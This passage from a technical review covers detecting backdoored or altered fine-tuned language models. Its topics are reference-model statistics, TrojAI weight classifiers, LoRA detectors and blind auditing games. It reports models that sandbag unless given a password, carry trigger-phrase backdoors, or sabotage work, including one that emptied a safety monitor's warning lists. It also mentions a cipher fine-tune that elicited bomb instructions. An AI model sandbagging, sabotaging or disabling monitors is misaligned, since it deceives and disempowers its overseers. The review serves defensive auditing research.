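Guessing would get all 17 pairs right about once in 131,000 attempts, so the weights contained usable evidence. When the language model could compare a model with its clean sibling, it could identify which changes came from ordinary training. Without a sibling for comparison, it often found the altered output but did not classify it as a backdoor because it had not found the trigger.

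However, the two tasks also differ in whether they require a threshold. Exactly one model in each pair has a backdoor, so the language model only has to choose the more suspicious one. The auditor with thirty models needs a threshold because perhaps none of them has a backdoor. Some of the gap between 17 and 2 may therefore come from this difference rather than from the clean sibling.

### How many siblings a low error rate requires

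If the auditor assumes that clean scores follow a normal distribution, a z of 5 has a probability of about one in 3.5 million. She can't check that assumption with 22 siblings, because none of them would be anywhere near so extreme. A safer calculation uses only the order of the scores. The probability that a clean suspect would rank as high as this one, its p-value, is at most

p = (1 + number of clean siblings that score at least as high) / (n + 1)

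where n is the number of clean siblings. The reasoning is simple. If the suspect is clean and came about in the same way as the siblings, it is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the order, so it comes first with probability 1/(n + 1). No suspect can have a smaller p-value than that, however extreme its score.

| Clean siblings | Smallest possible p-value | False alarms expected among 29 clean models |
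|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16.7% | 4.8 |
| 22 | 4.3% | 1.3 |
| 99 | 1% | 0.3 |
| 999 | 0.1% | 0.03 |

The last column assumes that she flags every model that outscores all the siblings. Bulut's 22 siblings are therefore too few to support a false positive rate of 0.1%, and using all 320 clean test models as references wouldn't be enough either. Using five siblings is nonetheless common. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, also trained five clean controls for each base model. If a single clean model sets the threshold, as in Khilar's Qwen test, the next clean model would exceed it half the time. Five siblings can still be enough for Khilar's main task, since naming the most suspicious word in a model doesn't depend on a false positive rate.

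Testing many suspects together makes the limit tighter. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard choice, keeps the expected share of clean models among those it flags below a chosen level. Deng and Fu (2026), in *Smoothed Conformal Testing with Small Calibration Sets*, show how a small set of references can stop it from flagging any models. With 22 siblings, 30 suspects and a level of 5%, their formula implies that the procedure flags either no models or at least 27. To flag just one, the auditor would need 599 siblings.

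Deng and Fu also study using random numbers to spread out tied ranks, which gets around the limit. A suspect that outscores all 22 siblings then gets a p-value drawn at random between 0 and 1/23. The false positive rate is correct on average, but at a threshold of 0.1% such a suspect has only a 2.3% chance of being flagged, so the decision would depend mostly on the random draw. They conclude that randomising doesn't generally replace a larger set of references.

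These rates hold only on average over many possible sets of siblings, and the auditor has one set. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) reports that a nominal false positive rate of 1% can easily turn out above 1.5%, even with 1,600 references. With 22 siblings and a threshold at the highest clean score, there is about a 10% chance that the true rate is above 10%. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out that p-values sharing one reference set also depend on one another. If the clean siblings happen to be unusually alike, all thirty suspects will look more suspicious.

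For small models, she can train more siblings. Bulut's 1,520 fine-tunes took 38.5 hours on one workstation, including behaviour checks, so 999 would take about 25 hours. For an 8-billion-parameter model, which is thirty times as large, the same work would take about a month if the time grows in proportion to size.

### Using the group itself: the example of federated learning

If she can't train any siblings, she has to judge the thirty models against one another. Researchers have studied this problem for years in federated learning, where many participants train copies of one model on their own data and a central server combines their updates without seeing the data. A malicious participant can send a poisoned update, and the server often has no trusted examples to compare it with.

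*Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017) introduced Krum, a rule for choosing one of n updates when at most f of them are malicious. For each update, the server adds up the squared distances to the n − f − 2 closest other updates. It keeps the update with the lowest total, which should be close to what honest training would produce.

The rule requires n to be greater than 2f + 2, so a group of thirty can contain at most thirteen malicious updates. With f = 13, the rule scores each update by its distances to its 15 nearest neighbours. If all thirteen malicious updates are nearly identical, each has only twelve others like it, so at least three of its neighbours must be honest. The distances to those three keep the rule from selecting a malicious update that is far from the honest ones. If most of the updates were malicious, they could form the tightest cluster, and the honest updates would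 look like the outliers.

Comparing weights by distance can miss carefully designed attacks, so *FLARE* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) compares the models' internal representations. The server gives each update a trust score based on how far its representations are from those of the others, then reduces the influence of distrusted updates instead of discarding them. In the paper's tests, this protected the shared model against several attacks, including backdoors, but the method still assumes that most participants are honest.

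Both rules can penalise honest participants. Krum assumes that honest updates lie close together, as *Cronus* (2019) explains, and this assumption fails when participants have different kinds of data. *FedREDefense* describes this as a general weakness of defences that compare participants with one another, and says that large numbers of attackers are another. It instead judges each update by whether genuine training could have produced it. Under Krum, a clinic with Portuguese records in a mostly English group could have a high total in every round, so the shared model would never learn from it. The auditor would face the same problem with the Portuguese medical model.

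### When a reference is itself altered

Judging the thirty models against one another can also put an altered model among the references. Suppose one contractor put the same backdoor in two models. When the auditor tests one, the other is in the reference group. In the "ledger" example, replacing the clean score of 2.8 with another 4.0 raises both the mean and the standard deviation, and the suspect's z falls from 5.1 to 1.7.

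*Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (Bashari, Sesia and Romano, 2025) studied this effect on tabular data and images. It showed that contaminated references usually cause missed outliers rather than false alarms, if outliers tend to score higher than normal examples. In six image tests with 5% contamination and a target false positive rate of 1%, the actual rate was 0.4%. With clean references, the method would have caught almost twice as many outliers.

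Trying to fix this by discarding the highest-scoring references also removes clean ones that happen to be unusual, and in the same tests it raised the false positive rate to 3.6%. Using only references known to be clean failed because there were at most 50 of them. The smallest possible p-value was therefore about 2%, so the method could never flag anything at the 1% level.

Bashari and colleagues had more success by examining the 50 highest-scoring references and removing only the true outliers. This caught 1.8 times as many outliers as using the full reference set, at a false positive rate of 0.8%. The auditor could likewise investigate her strangest references before relying on them, but this would be harder than checking images, which a person can label at a glance. Confirming that a model is clean is the problem she started with, so training the references herself is still safer.

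### When the siblings come from different recipes

References that she trains herself may be too much alike. The rank calculation assumes that a clean suspect was trained the same way as the siblings, but real contractors choose their own learning rates, amounts of data and languages. Bulut trained the references on the same kinds of tasks as the test models, with the same training settings, and did not try any other recipe, so the false positive rate of 2.2% applies to those conditions. Khilar's rescaling corrects for the size of the weight change, but it can't correct for a difference in subject or language.

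A detector that otherwise works well can fail when its calibration data differs from the test data. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) applied Zhong and Raghunathan's monitor, which learns the normal range of a model's activations, to backdoored models that act as agents. The paper reports an extreme false positive rate and attributes it to this mismatch.

The auditor can vary her references, for example by using several learning rates and languages. This reduces false alarms, but a wider spread among clean siblings also makes an altered model harder to detect. Khilar had this problem with a since-abandoned rule that ignored any part of a suspect whose weights had changed too little compared with the clean models. The limit depended on the smallest clean value, so adding more clean models could only loosen the limit.

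Clean siblings that resemble the suspect usually make a better comparison. Suppose a Portuguese medical model has a z-score of 6 against siblings trained on English customer service. If the score falls to 1 against clean siblings that the investigator has trained on Portuguese medical text, the model's language and subject probably explain the original high score. A backdoored customer service model should still stand out from clean siblings trained for the same job.

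But close matching leaves fewer references. If eight of the thirty models come from one contractor with its own recipe, it is natural to compare each with the other seven, but then the smallest possible p-value is 1/8, or 12.5%. To reach 1%, she would have to train 92 more models with that recipe, which she could do only if the contractor told her what it was.

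## Detectors trained on collections of clean and poisoned models

Researchers train a large collection of models, plant backdoors in some of them, and fit a classifier to tell the backdoored models from the clean ones. This provides examples of backdoored models, which an auditor doesn't get from clean siblings alone. The classifier learns which differences matter, but only from the kinds of backdoor and ordinary training in the collection.

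### TrojAI's hidden test models

TrojAI, the US programme on hidden backdoors, tested this approach on the largest scale. It began in 2020. Reese and colleagues report that the organisers trained 19,264 models, about half of them with a backdoor (a "trojan" in the programme's terms), and released them in rounds. The first rounds used image classifiers that read traffic signs. Later rounds covered object detection, several language tasks, malware detection, agents that learn to navigate simulated worlds, and language models of up to 9 billion parameters.

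In a typical round, the competing teams received labelled training models, while the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) kept the test models on its own server. Teams submitted their detectors as sealed software packages, which ran on that server without internet access. They could submit about twice a day, so a team could gradually fit its detector to the test models by watching its score. NIST held back another group of models to check for this. The organisers made the training sets smaller over time, from 1,000 models in the first image round to only one clean and one poisoned model in some later rounds.

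TrojAI first ranked detectors by cross-entropy. If a detector gives a model probability p of being poisoned, the penalty is −log p when the model is poisoned and −log(1 − p) when it is clean. For a clean model, the penalty is 4.6 if the detector gives a 99% probability of poisoning and 2.3 if it gives 90%, although both lead to the same wrong decision. A detector that always outputs 50% scores 0.69. Early detectors were often right but overconfident, and teams spent much of their time adjusting probabilities instead of improving detection. The programme therefore made AUC its main measure. But a high AUC does not give the auditor a threshold for deciding which of her thirty models to reject.

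The test models also had unusually reliable backdoors. In one language-model round, every trigger had to work more than 95% of the time. Researchers later reran the detectors on models that the organisers had left out because their backdoors worked less often. For models that answer questions about a text, the median submission's AUC fell by less than 0.05. For the language models, four detectors had scored a perfect 1.0 in the original round, but their results varied widely on twelve models with weaker backdoors, and the worst was close to guessing.

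NIST's *Results* page warns that a leaderboard score applies only to the dataset used to compute it and does not indicate a detector's general quality. Linear weight classification shows why this matters.

### Linear weight classification

In *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) found that the average size of a model's weight matrices was no better than chance at separating clean from poisoned models in one TrojAI round, even though poisoned models might be expected to have larger weights because they have to react strongly to a small trigger. A classifier that considered the size of each matrix separately was right 64% of the time, so the weights did contain some evidence. Huster and colleagues then asked whether a classifier could use the individual weights directly.

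They train a separate classifier for each model architecture, so that the same position in the file always refers to the same weight. Their standard method has five steps:

1. Flatten each tensor (a matrix or other block of weights) into a list of numbers.
2. Subtract the same tensor of the reference model, usually the public model from which all the others were fine-tuned.
3. Divide the tensor by its standard deviation.
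4. Fit a small classifier to each tensor alone, and keep the 25 tensors whose classifiers work best on models left out of the fitting.
5. Within those tensors, keep the 1,000 weights that best separate clean from poisoned models, and fit a logistic regression to them.

The logistic regression gives the probability that a model is poisoned as

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

where x is the list of 1,000 normalised weights, and the classifier learns w and b from the labelled models.

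Subtracting the reference model helps only because each model's differences are then divided by their standard deviation. By itself, the subtraction would achieve nothing, since it shifts every model by the same amount. Suppose one fine-tune changes three weights by 0.001, −0.002 and 0.001, and another, trained with larger steps, changes them by 0.002, −0.004 and 0.002. Dividing each set of changes by its standard deviation makes the two identical. Without the subtraction, the base model's much larger weights would determine the standard deviation, and the second fine-tune would still look twice as altered as the first. Khilar's rescaling of suspects trained at a different learning rate solves much the same problem.

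Choosing the weights that best separate clean from poisoned models is risky because, out of millions, some will separate them by chance. With 48 clean models, 48 poisoned ones and 25 million weights, about 1,000 weights would have an AUC above 0.74 or below 0.26 even if none were related to the backdoor. A classifier can therefore do very well on its training models and be useless on new ones, so the table shows the AUC on TrojAI's hidden test models.

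| Round | Task | Training models | Linear classifier | Without reference subtraction | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Object detection | 144 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| 11 | Image classification | 288 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 13 | Object detection | 121 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| 14 | Simulated agents | 238 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15 | Question answering | 120 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
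| 16 | Simulated agents | 222 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

These results are impressive for such a simple method, especially since most competitors tailored their detectors to each round. Subtracting the reference raised the AUC by 0.06 in round 10 and 0.07 in round 15. It made no difference for the simulated agents, which started from random weights and so had no common base to subtract.

The AUC fell from 0.96 in round 10 to 0.52 in round 13, although both rounds involved object detection. In round 13, the test models had different triggers from the training models and came from a different distribution. The only method to exceed 0.8 searched for the trigger. An auditor with thirty purchased models is probably in a similar position to the round 13 teams, because she does not know how the contractors trained their models or what an attacker might have planted.

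Round 16 shows the problem with thresholds. The classifier ranked the models well, with an AUC of 0.89, but its cross-entropy was 0.69, no better than giving every model a 50% probability of being poisoned.

The method generally needs about 50 training models per architecture. Round 9 had only 210 models for nine combinations of task and architecture, or about 23 per classifier, and many of the classifiers did poorly. Even with the round's test models added to the training set, the average AUC on held-out models was only 0.77.

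### Sorting the weights of models with different random starts

Models that start from different random weights can store the same units in a different order, so their weights, like their activations, can't be compared position by position. Huster and colleagues therefore sort each tensor's values from smallest to largest. The lists (0.3, −0.1, 0.7) and (0.7, 0.3, −0.1) both become (−0.1, 0.3, 0.7). Sorting discards each weight's original position, but the classifier can still learn, for example, that the tenth-largest value in a certain layer tends to be higher in poisoned models.

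Sorting was tested on networks from a 2022 competition. *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) describes that competition. The table compares these networks with three architectures from TrojAI's round 11, where all the models came from public pre-trained ones.

| Models | Starting point | AUC unsorted | AUC sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, small convolutional network | Random | 0.54 | 0.87 |
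| Photographs in 10 classes, ResNet | Random | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Photographs in 100 classes, ResNet | Random | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| German traffic signs, vision transformer | Random | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| Round 11, MobileNet | Pre-trained | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Round 11, ResNet | Pre-trained | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Round 11, vision transformer | Pre-trained | 0.98 | 0.81 |

Sorting the weights makes models comparable when they were trained from different random starts. In models fine-tuned from the same base, weights at the same position still correspond. Sorting discards that correspondence and usually lowers the AUC, though it is unclear by how much, since the classifier that used sorted weights scored 0.99 on the round 11 leaderboard. The auditor's thirty models share a base, so she should not sort their weights.

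Huster and colleagues also trained 400 small networks to recognise clothing, with two kinds of trigger. A sorted classifier trained on only one kind detected the other with an AUC of 0.83 to 1.00. Weight classifiers can therefore generalise to a new trigger, at least when the rest of the training stays the same.

The 2022 competition tested whether attackers could hide from detectors. Its organisers trained 3,000 networks for the main detection task, with a training penalty on the poisoned ones for differing from clean networks. Three established detectors scored AUCs of only 0.63 to 0.74. The winning team reached 0.9998, partly by using simple statistics of each layer's weights. In the final round, the organisers used a stealthier attack from one of the competing teams. The established detectors' AUCs fell to between 0.49 and 0.60, but two teams still scored 1.00, one of them with a classifier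 that took the weights directly as input.

Mazeika and colleagues conclude that new detectors may still find a backdoor that evades existing ones. However, defenders had an advantage in the competition's main task, because the labelled networks contained the same kinds of attack as the hidden ones.

### Classifiers for LoRA adapters

The same approach takes less compute for LoRA adapters. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina et al., 2026) reduces each adapter to twenty numbers by computing five statistics of the weight change ΔW for each of the four attention matrices in one layer. The statistics are the largest singular value, its share of the total, the overall size of the change, the entropy of the singular values, and the kurtosis of the entries, which is high when a few entries are extreme.

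Entropy measures how evenly the change spreads over its directions. If π_j is the share of singular value j in the total, then

H = −Σ_j π_j log π_j

If the singular values are 8, 1 and 1, the largest makes up 0.8 of their sum and the entropy is 0.64. If they are 4, 3 and 3, the largest share falls to 0.4 and the entropy rises to 1.09. A backdoor is expected to concentrate the change in fewer directions than ordinary training does, because it links one trigger to one response.

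Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues trained a separate logistic regression for each of three base models, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B. Each classifier learned from 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters and made no errors on a test set of 50 clean and 50 poisoned ones. Only 1%, 3% or 5% of the data used to train each poisoned adapter was poisoned. Bulut's weight page, by contrast, had failed on adapters.

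No single statistic achieved this. Averaged over the four matrices, the best statistic was kurtosis for Llama (AUC 0.98), largest share for Qwen (0.83) and entropy for Gemma (0.82). The signature therefore differs between base models, so each new one needs its own labelled adapters.

Perfect separation is also weaker evidence than it sounds. With only 50 clean test adapters, the true false positive rate could still be nearly 6%. More importantly, the test adapters closely resembled the training ones. The poisoned ones had the same two triggers, the rare token "cf" and the phrase "Important update:", and the same range of poisoning rates. The clean ones came from four of the eight datasets the classifier had already seen. The paper does not name the ordinary data used to train the poisoned adapters, so the classifier may partly have learned to recognise differences in that data rather than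 poisoning.

The experiments did not test base models above about 3 billion parameters, unfamiliar kinds of trigger, or attackers trying to evade the detector. TrojAI offers some indirect, discouraging evidence about unfamiliar training recipes. According to Reese and colleagues, many of its detectors handled new architectures and datasets but were extremely sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate and the number of passes through the data.

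### Data-free detectors and the study of 30,000 models

Data-free detectors need neither clean inputs nor prior knowledge of the attack, which would suit an auditor who has only the model file. *Unveiling the Pitfalls of Data-Free Backdoor Detection Against Pre-Trained Models* (2026) tested such detectors on more than 30,000 models with common backdoor attacks. Despite strong reported results, the existing detectors failed on most pre-trained models, on which researchers had rarely evaluated them. The study concludes that they give a false sense of security. It improved them, but serious gaps remained. It then proposed a new detector based on convergence speed, which outperformed the existing ones, though some attacks still evade detection.

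A few months earlier, Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, had reported much better results for a data-free detector called DFBScanner. It examines only the last layer of an image classifier, where each class i has its own weights w_i and offset b_i. The score for that class is

z_i = w_i · f + b_i

where f is the list of features that the earlier layers extract from the image. To send every image with the trigger to one class, the attacker needs that class's score to exceed all the others. Training on poisoned images therefore tends to raise the class's weights or offset, or to distort their distribution. DFBScanner combines several measures of such distortion and flags a model if one class stands out.

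On a benchmark with more than 5,000 backdoored models, DFBScanner detected 97.2% of the backdoored models and wrongly flagged 0.95% of the clean ones, taking about a millisecond per model. No earlier data-free method that its developers tested detected more than 64.1% of the backdoors, which fits the larger study's finding that such methods are unreliable. DFBScanner's figures come from its developers' own benchmark. They chose its measures by checking which ones worked in different settings, so it may do less well on models unlike the ones they checked.

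It would also be hard to use on the auditor's thirty models. A language model's last layer has a row of weights for each token in the vocabulary, and a backdoor that makes the model repeat "hate" might conceivably distort one row. The "Quartz ledger:" backdoor doesn't favour any particular token, so no row should stand out. LoRA adapters often leave the last layer unchanged anyway.

### Natural trojans and the meaning of a false positive

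All these false positive rates depend on labels that record whether somebody planted a backdoor. The labels do not count natural trojans, which are exploitable shortcuts that a model learns by itself. Reese and colleagues give the example of a system that classifies aerial photographs. If schools in its training data usually have a football pitch and military bases rarely do, the system may treat a pitch as strong evidence of a school. An army that learned this could hide a base by building a pitch on it.

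TrojAI researchers looked for signs of natural trojans by listing the clean models that at least half the teams had misjudged. If independent detectors make the same mistake about a model, something about the model itself may be causing it. The listed models made up between 4% and 14% of the clean models in nine of the first twelve rounds, and at most 3% in the other three.

The misjudged models had often undergone stronger adversarial training, in which the developer trains a model on slightly distorted inputs to make it harder to fool. In one round of text classifiers, half of the misjudged models were trained on the same grocery reviews, one of eleven possible datasets. But neither pattern held in every round, and many clean models with the same properties were classified correctly. The researchers did not establish that the misjudged models contained exploitable shortcuts. Some datasets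 may simply have been unfamiliar to the detectors.

In a more direct test, the researchers searched for a small patch that would make each clean and poisoned traffic-sign model from round 11 misread signs. In poisoned models, the search sometimes rediscovered the planted trigger. Among the patches that worked more than 80% of the time on a class with a planted trigger, 73% produced the same wrong label as that trigger. After the researchers excluded patches that matched a planted trigger in this way, clean and poisoned models were about equally easy to fool. Patches on clean models were generally less effective than planted triggers, which almost always worked. Reese and colleagues conclude that natural weaknesses did not appear to distort the round's scores, but some could still be dangerous.

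They also tried to measure such weaknesses without a patch. For one class of image, they compared the model's error rate p when some incidental attribute was present with its error rate p′ when it was absent:

S = (p − p′) / √( p*(1 − p*)(1/n + 1/n′) )

Here n and n′ are the numbers of images in the two groups, and p* is the error rate for both groups together. In a classifier of satellite photographs, the score for military facilities reached −14.3 when the attribute was being taken between 8 and 9 in the morning. The researchers tried many time windows and kept the most extreme score, but chance is very unlikely to produce a value that extreme. A bigger problem is that the method assumes attributes such as time and place are unrelated. If most of the morning photographs came from one region, the region might explain the difference.

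One TrojAI team, from Purdue University, developed Ex-Ray to discount natural triggers. Ex-Ray identifies the internal units that normally distinguish two classes, such as two kinds of traffic sign. When a scanner finds a patch that turns one class into the other, Ex-Ray checks whether the patch acts on the same units. If it does, the patch probably imitates the second class, and Ex-Ray treats it as natural. This raised one scanner's accuracy by 17 to 41 percentage points, depending on the test.

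Whether an auditor should flag a model with an accidental backdoor depends on whether she is looking for tampering or deciding if the model is safe to deploy. Suppose a clean customer service model learned from its data that customers who mention a loyalty card always get a refund. Nobody planted this pattern, so accusing the contractor would be unjust, and a benchmark would count flagging the model as a false positive. But any customer who discovered the pattern could exploit it, so the company would be right not to deploy the model. A classifier trained on TrojAI's labels learns to ignore such models because they are labeled clean. A low false positive rate therefore means that a detector rarely flags models nobody tampered with, but the models it passes may still be unsafe.

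### Weight analysis and model size

Reese and colleagues conclude that weight analysis is fast and works best on small models when reference models are available, but is much less effective on large, complex models. One team's detection accuracy fell as the models grew, with the dataset and type of trigger held fixed. A larger model can spread a backdoor across more weights, so each one needs to change less. The programme also found that backdoors are easier to hide in models with far more capacity than their task requires. Huster and colleagues saw some sign of this in round 9, where their classifier did better on two smaller question-answering models than on the larger RoBERTa.

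Model size may be only part of the explanation. A larger model gives the classifier more numbers to learn from, so the classifier needs more training models, and those take a lot of compute to produce. TrojAI's two language-model detection rounds had only 24 and 147 models in total, compared with more than 1,000 in most of the image rounds. Models of different sizes often differ in architecture as well.

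The conclusion may also be too pessimistic for the auditor. TrojAI trained models from scratch where it could, partly to make the problem harder. Reese and colleagues say that detection becomes significantly easier when all the models come from one known source, because a detector can examine how each model changed from that source. The auditor has the base model, so she can do this whatever the model's size. Her main difficulty is finding enough labelled siblings that resemble what the contractors supplied.

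Even an accurate weight classifier gives her only a probability and does not reveal the trigger, so she would have little to show a contractor who denied the accusation. Trigger inversion, which searches for an input that activates the backdoor, can provide that evidence. Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the most successful approach in the programme, especially as the models got larger. The best trigger-inversion detector had an AUC above 0.9 in most of the rounds where teams reported results for it.

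One TrojAI team suggests using weight analysis to select suspicious models, then trigger inversion to check whether they are poisoned. This makes sense for image classifiers, where the inversion search can try each class as the target. For large language models, Reese and colleagues warn that the number of possible inputs makes traditional detection computationally infeasible.

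## Blind tests of finding the altered model

Most detectors described so far were tested by researchers who knew which models were altered and what to look for. In a blind test, one group plants a behaviour, and a person or an AI agent has to find it without that knowledge. Blind tests differ in what the auditor knows, most importantly in whether the auditor can assume that the model has been altered.

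### AuditBench: naming a behaviour in a model known to be altered

Each of the 56 models in *AuditBench* has a hidden behaviour, so the auditor only has to identify it. The auditor, an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, questions a model until it has written 25,000 tokens, then lists ten guesses. A run succeeds if any guess is right. The agent does 16 runs on each model with each set of tools.

Three of the tools exploit the format of a conversation. Text completion gives the model raw text to continue, user sampling makes it write the user's next message, and prefilling supplies the first words of its answer. In the "scaffolded" versions, a second language model, rather than the agent, writes many varied inputs for the tool.

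| Tool added to ordinary chat | Runs that named the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, user sampling or prefilling | 34.5–35.0% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Reports from Petri, which tests models in simulated scenarios | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

Tools that read or change activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the milder of two kinds of training against confession. After the stronger training, these tools lowered the rate by three or four percentage points. On the hardest models, which had learned from transcripts and had the stronger training, nine of the twelve added tools did worse than chat alone.

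Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, suspect that the stronger training made the models less able to describe their own behaviour, rather than better at hiding it. They think the same is probably true of backdoored models. If so, even clever questioning would not get the "Quartz ledger:" model to describe its backdoor.

Useful evidence often didn't help the agent, a problem AuditBench calls the tool-to-agent gap. The agent ignored some tools, such as unscaffolded text completion, which it didn't use in two thirds of the runs. Other tools distracted it. After reading Petri's reports, the agent questioned the model about a third as often as usual, and half of those runs tested ideas taken from the reports, such as self-preservation. Steering towards honesty made models admit to faults they didn't have.

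The agent also failed to interpret good clues. One model writes code that fits only particular test cases and presents it as a complete solution. The clues from a sparse autoencoder were about the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. An auditor with one of the ranked word lists from earlier sections would face the same difficulty, since she would still have to work out what a telling word meant. The agent did better with a model that criticises AI regulation, where features about AI governance raised its success from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16.

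AuditBench contains no clean models, and the agent always gives ten guesses, so these rates don't measure how often it would wrongly flag a clean model. An auditor with thirty models needs to know that.

### Two underperforming models among three decoys

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, ran the test closest to a police line-up. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged (performed worse on a test than they could) unless a password appeared in the prompt. A second team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to identify them by reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining activations. In a second phase, they had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. The table gives the second team's overall credence that each model was sandbagging.

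| Model | What the first team built | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger that imitates a much weaker model on most tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagger on hacking challenges only, with a habit of double negatives | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign, with the same habit | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign, sometimes switches language while reasoning | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign small model, padded with layers that do nothing | 95% | 95% |

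In the first phase, the auditors got only Oak right, and they concluded that Cedar was the only model fit to deploy. Coin tosses would do that badly 19% of the time, so one game can't prove that the tools were worse than guessing. The auditors' credences are probably also too extreme, because to win they had to give every sandbagger at least a 90% chance of sandbagging and every benign model at most 50%.

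Cedar had learned to reproduce the weaker model's next-token probabilities, so its errors looked like genuine mistakes. Benign models, however, often looked suspicious. An AI tool that read Baobab's transcripts flagged its 49.9% accuracy because it was so close to 50%. Yew was a padded copy of the auditors' own trusted reference model. The padding made it look larger, so the auditors expected more of it and mistook its ordinary failures for sandbagging.

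Changing the prompt was no more reliable. The auditors looked for prompts that unexpectedly raised a model's score, but these prompts raised the scores of Yew and the reference model more than Cedar's. Different models also responded to different prompts, so the auditors could not tell from one reference model how much improvement was normal.

The auditors' best evidence came from probes, simple classifiers trained to distinguish honest from dishonest statements using a model's activations. The probes gave Cedar high scores on many tasks, but they also reacted to the double negatives in Baobab and Oak, and the auditors didn't rely on them. Maple's score looked high only because the auditors had compared it with a small set of ordinary conversations. It no longer looked high when they used a larger and more varied set.

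Training the models helped more. When the auditors fine-tuned Cedar on a single correct answer from a stronger model, its scores rose sharply, and they changed their verdict. But Baobab also gained 10 percentage points on a science test after training, so they continued to suspect it. They ran out of time to train Oak on the hacking challenges, where a later check found that training raised its score by about 35 points. In the end, the auditors judged two of the five models correctly.

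An easier trial game used cruder sandbaggers and benign models with no odd habits. The auditors caught one of the two sandbaggers by reading transcripts, became moderately suspicious of the other by changing the prompt, and raised no false alarms. Harmless oddities therefore seem to cause many of the false alarms, so the Portuguese medical model could be wrongly flagged.

The rules also banned the comparisons this reference describes. The auditors were not allowed to compare the five models with one another or try to identify their base models, of which there were several. With access to the base model of Cedar and Oak, they could have seen that Cedar scored well below it on many tasks. The game is therefore weak evidence against model diffing, and better evidence about how easily people misjudge fine-tuned decoys.

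### Three saboteurs from one base

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) used five true sibling models. One was the shared base, a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with knowledge of Anthropic's internal code, and the other four came from it. Three of those four had learned to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data. The two benign models were the base and a fine-tune trained on documents derived from Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave.

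Petri produced about 2,100 test conversations, and a human auditor then had two hours to review the results. He classified all five models correctly. He was more than 97% confident that each of the three saboteurs was a saboteur, and less than 50% confident that either of the two benign models was. He probably didn't succeed by luck, because he had found clear examples of sabotage by all three saboteurs. When asked to repair a safety monitor that kept running out of memory, one saboteur emptied the lists of warning signs that the monitor searched for.

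On its own, the automated report identified only one saboteur. Petri had usually flagged the incriminating conversations of the other two, but averaging over thousands of conversations, many of which showed milder misbehaviour, hid them. CKA can miss a rare change for much the same reason.

The choice of reference also affected the results. All three saboteurs had clearly higher misalignment scores than the public version of Sonnet 4.5, but so did both benign models. Only comparing the siblings with each other showed that two of the saboteurs had average scores typical of the group.

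This case was also easy because the saboteurs were not trained to conceal their sabotage, and it spread to some coding tasks unrelated to Anthropic. If a backdoor needed an exact phrase to trigger it, the auditor would find no sabotage on unrelated tasks.

### An auditing agent for fine-tuning services

Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, built an agent for companies that let customers fine-tune their models. The agent can read the customer's training data and question the model before and after fine-tuning, and it gives each job a risk score from 0 to 10. They tested it on eight attacks and five benign fine-tunes, auditing each 20 times. The attacks included backdoors and training models to give harmful answers only in a secret cipher.

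| What the agent could do | Attacks detected at 1% false positives | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Question both models | 1.4% | 0.56 |
| Run a standard test of harmful requests | 19.4% | 0.76 |
| Read training examples | 23.1% | 0.85 |
| Read examples, question models and adapt the test to a suspected attack | 47.7% | 0.87 |
| All of this, plus summarise the whole dataset and run code | 56.2% | 0.81 |

The best result includes an impressive example, in which the agent learned one cipher from three training examples, used it to ask how to make a bomb, and decoded the harmful reply. But the auditor with thirty purchased models has no training data, so the first row is closest to her situation. In that row, the agent was barely better than chance.

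The false positive rate is based on 100 audits of only five benign models, so 1% means one audit. Allowing no false positives reduced detection with all the tools from 56.2% to 6.2%. Combining several audits may be more dependable. In a version that could only read data and question models, a second agent that reviewed ten audits before giving a score detected 49.4% of attacks with no false positives, compared with 5.6% for a single audit.

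Some benign fine-tunes got high scores for understandable reasons. One, trained on Kashmiri text, occasionally failed to refuse harmful requests, although its answers weren't very useful. Another had learned to write insecure code for teaching purposes. Even harmless training can weaken a model's refusals, and an agent with better tools finds more of these weaknesses. Egler and colleagues add that a strong enough auditor can get harmful answers out of a benign model, so such answers alone don't show that a customer meant harm.

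A larger set of clean fine-tunes gives a better estimate of how often false alarms occur. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) describes a method for finding poisoned tasks by comparing a model's answers with those of its base. In three runs on 48 clean fine-tunes, the method flagged one model, then two, then one. Three of the four alarms came from a single model that had learned to use the word "record" in nearly every answer to one task. The method couldn't tell a word learned in legitimate training from planted content. All 48 models shared most of their training data, so fine-tunes from thirty contractors would probably cause more alarms of this kind.

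### Hidden goals that auditors invent

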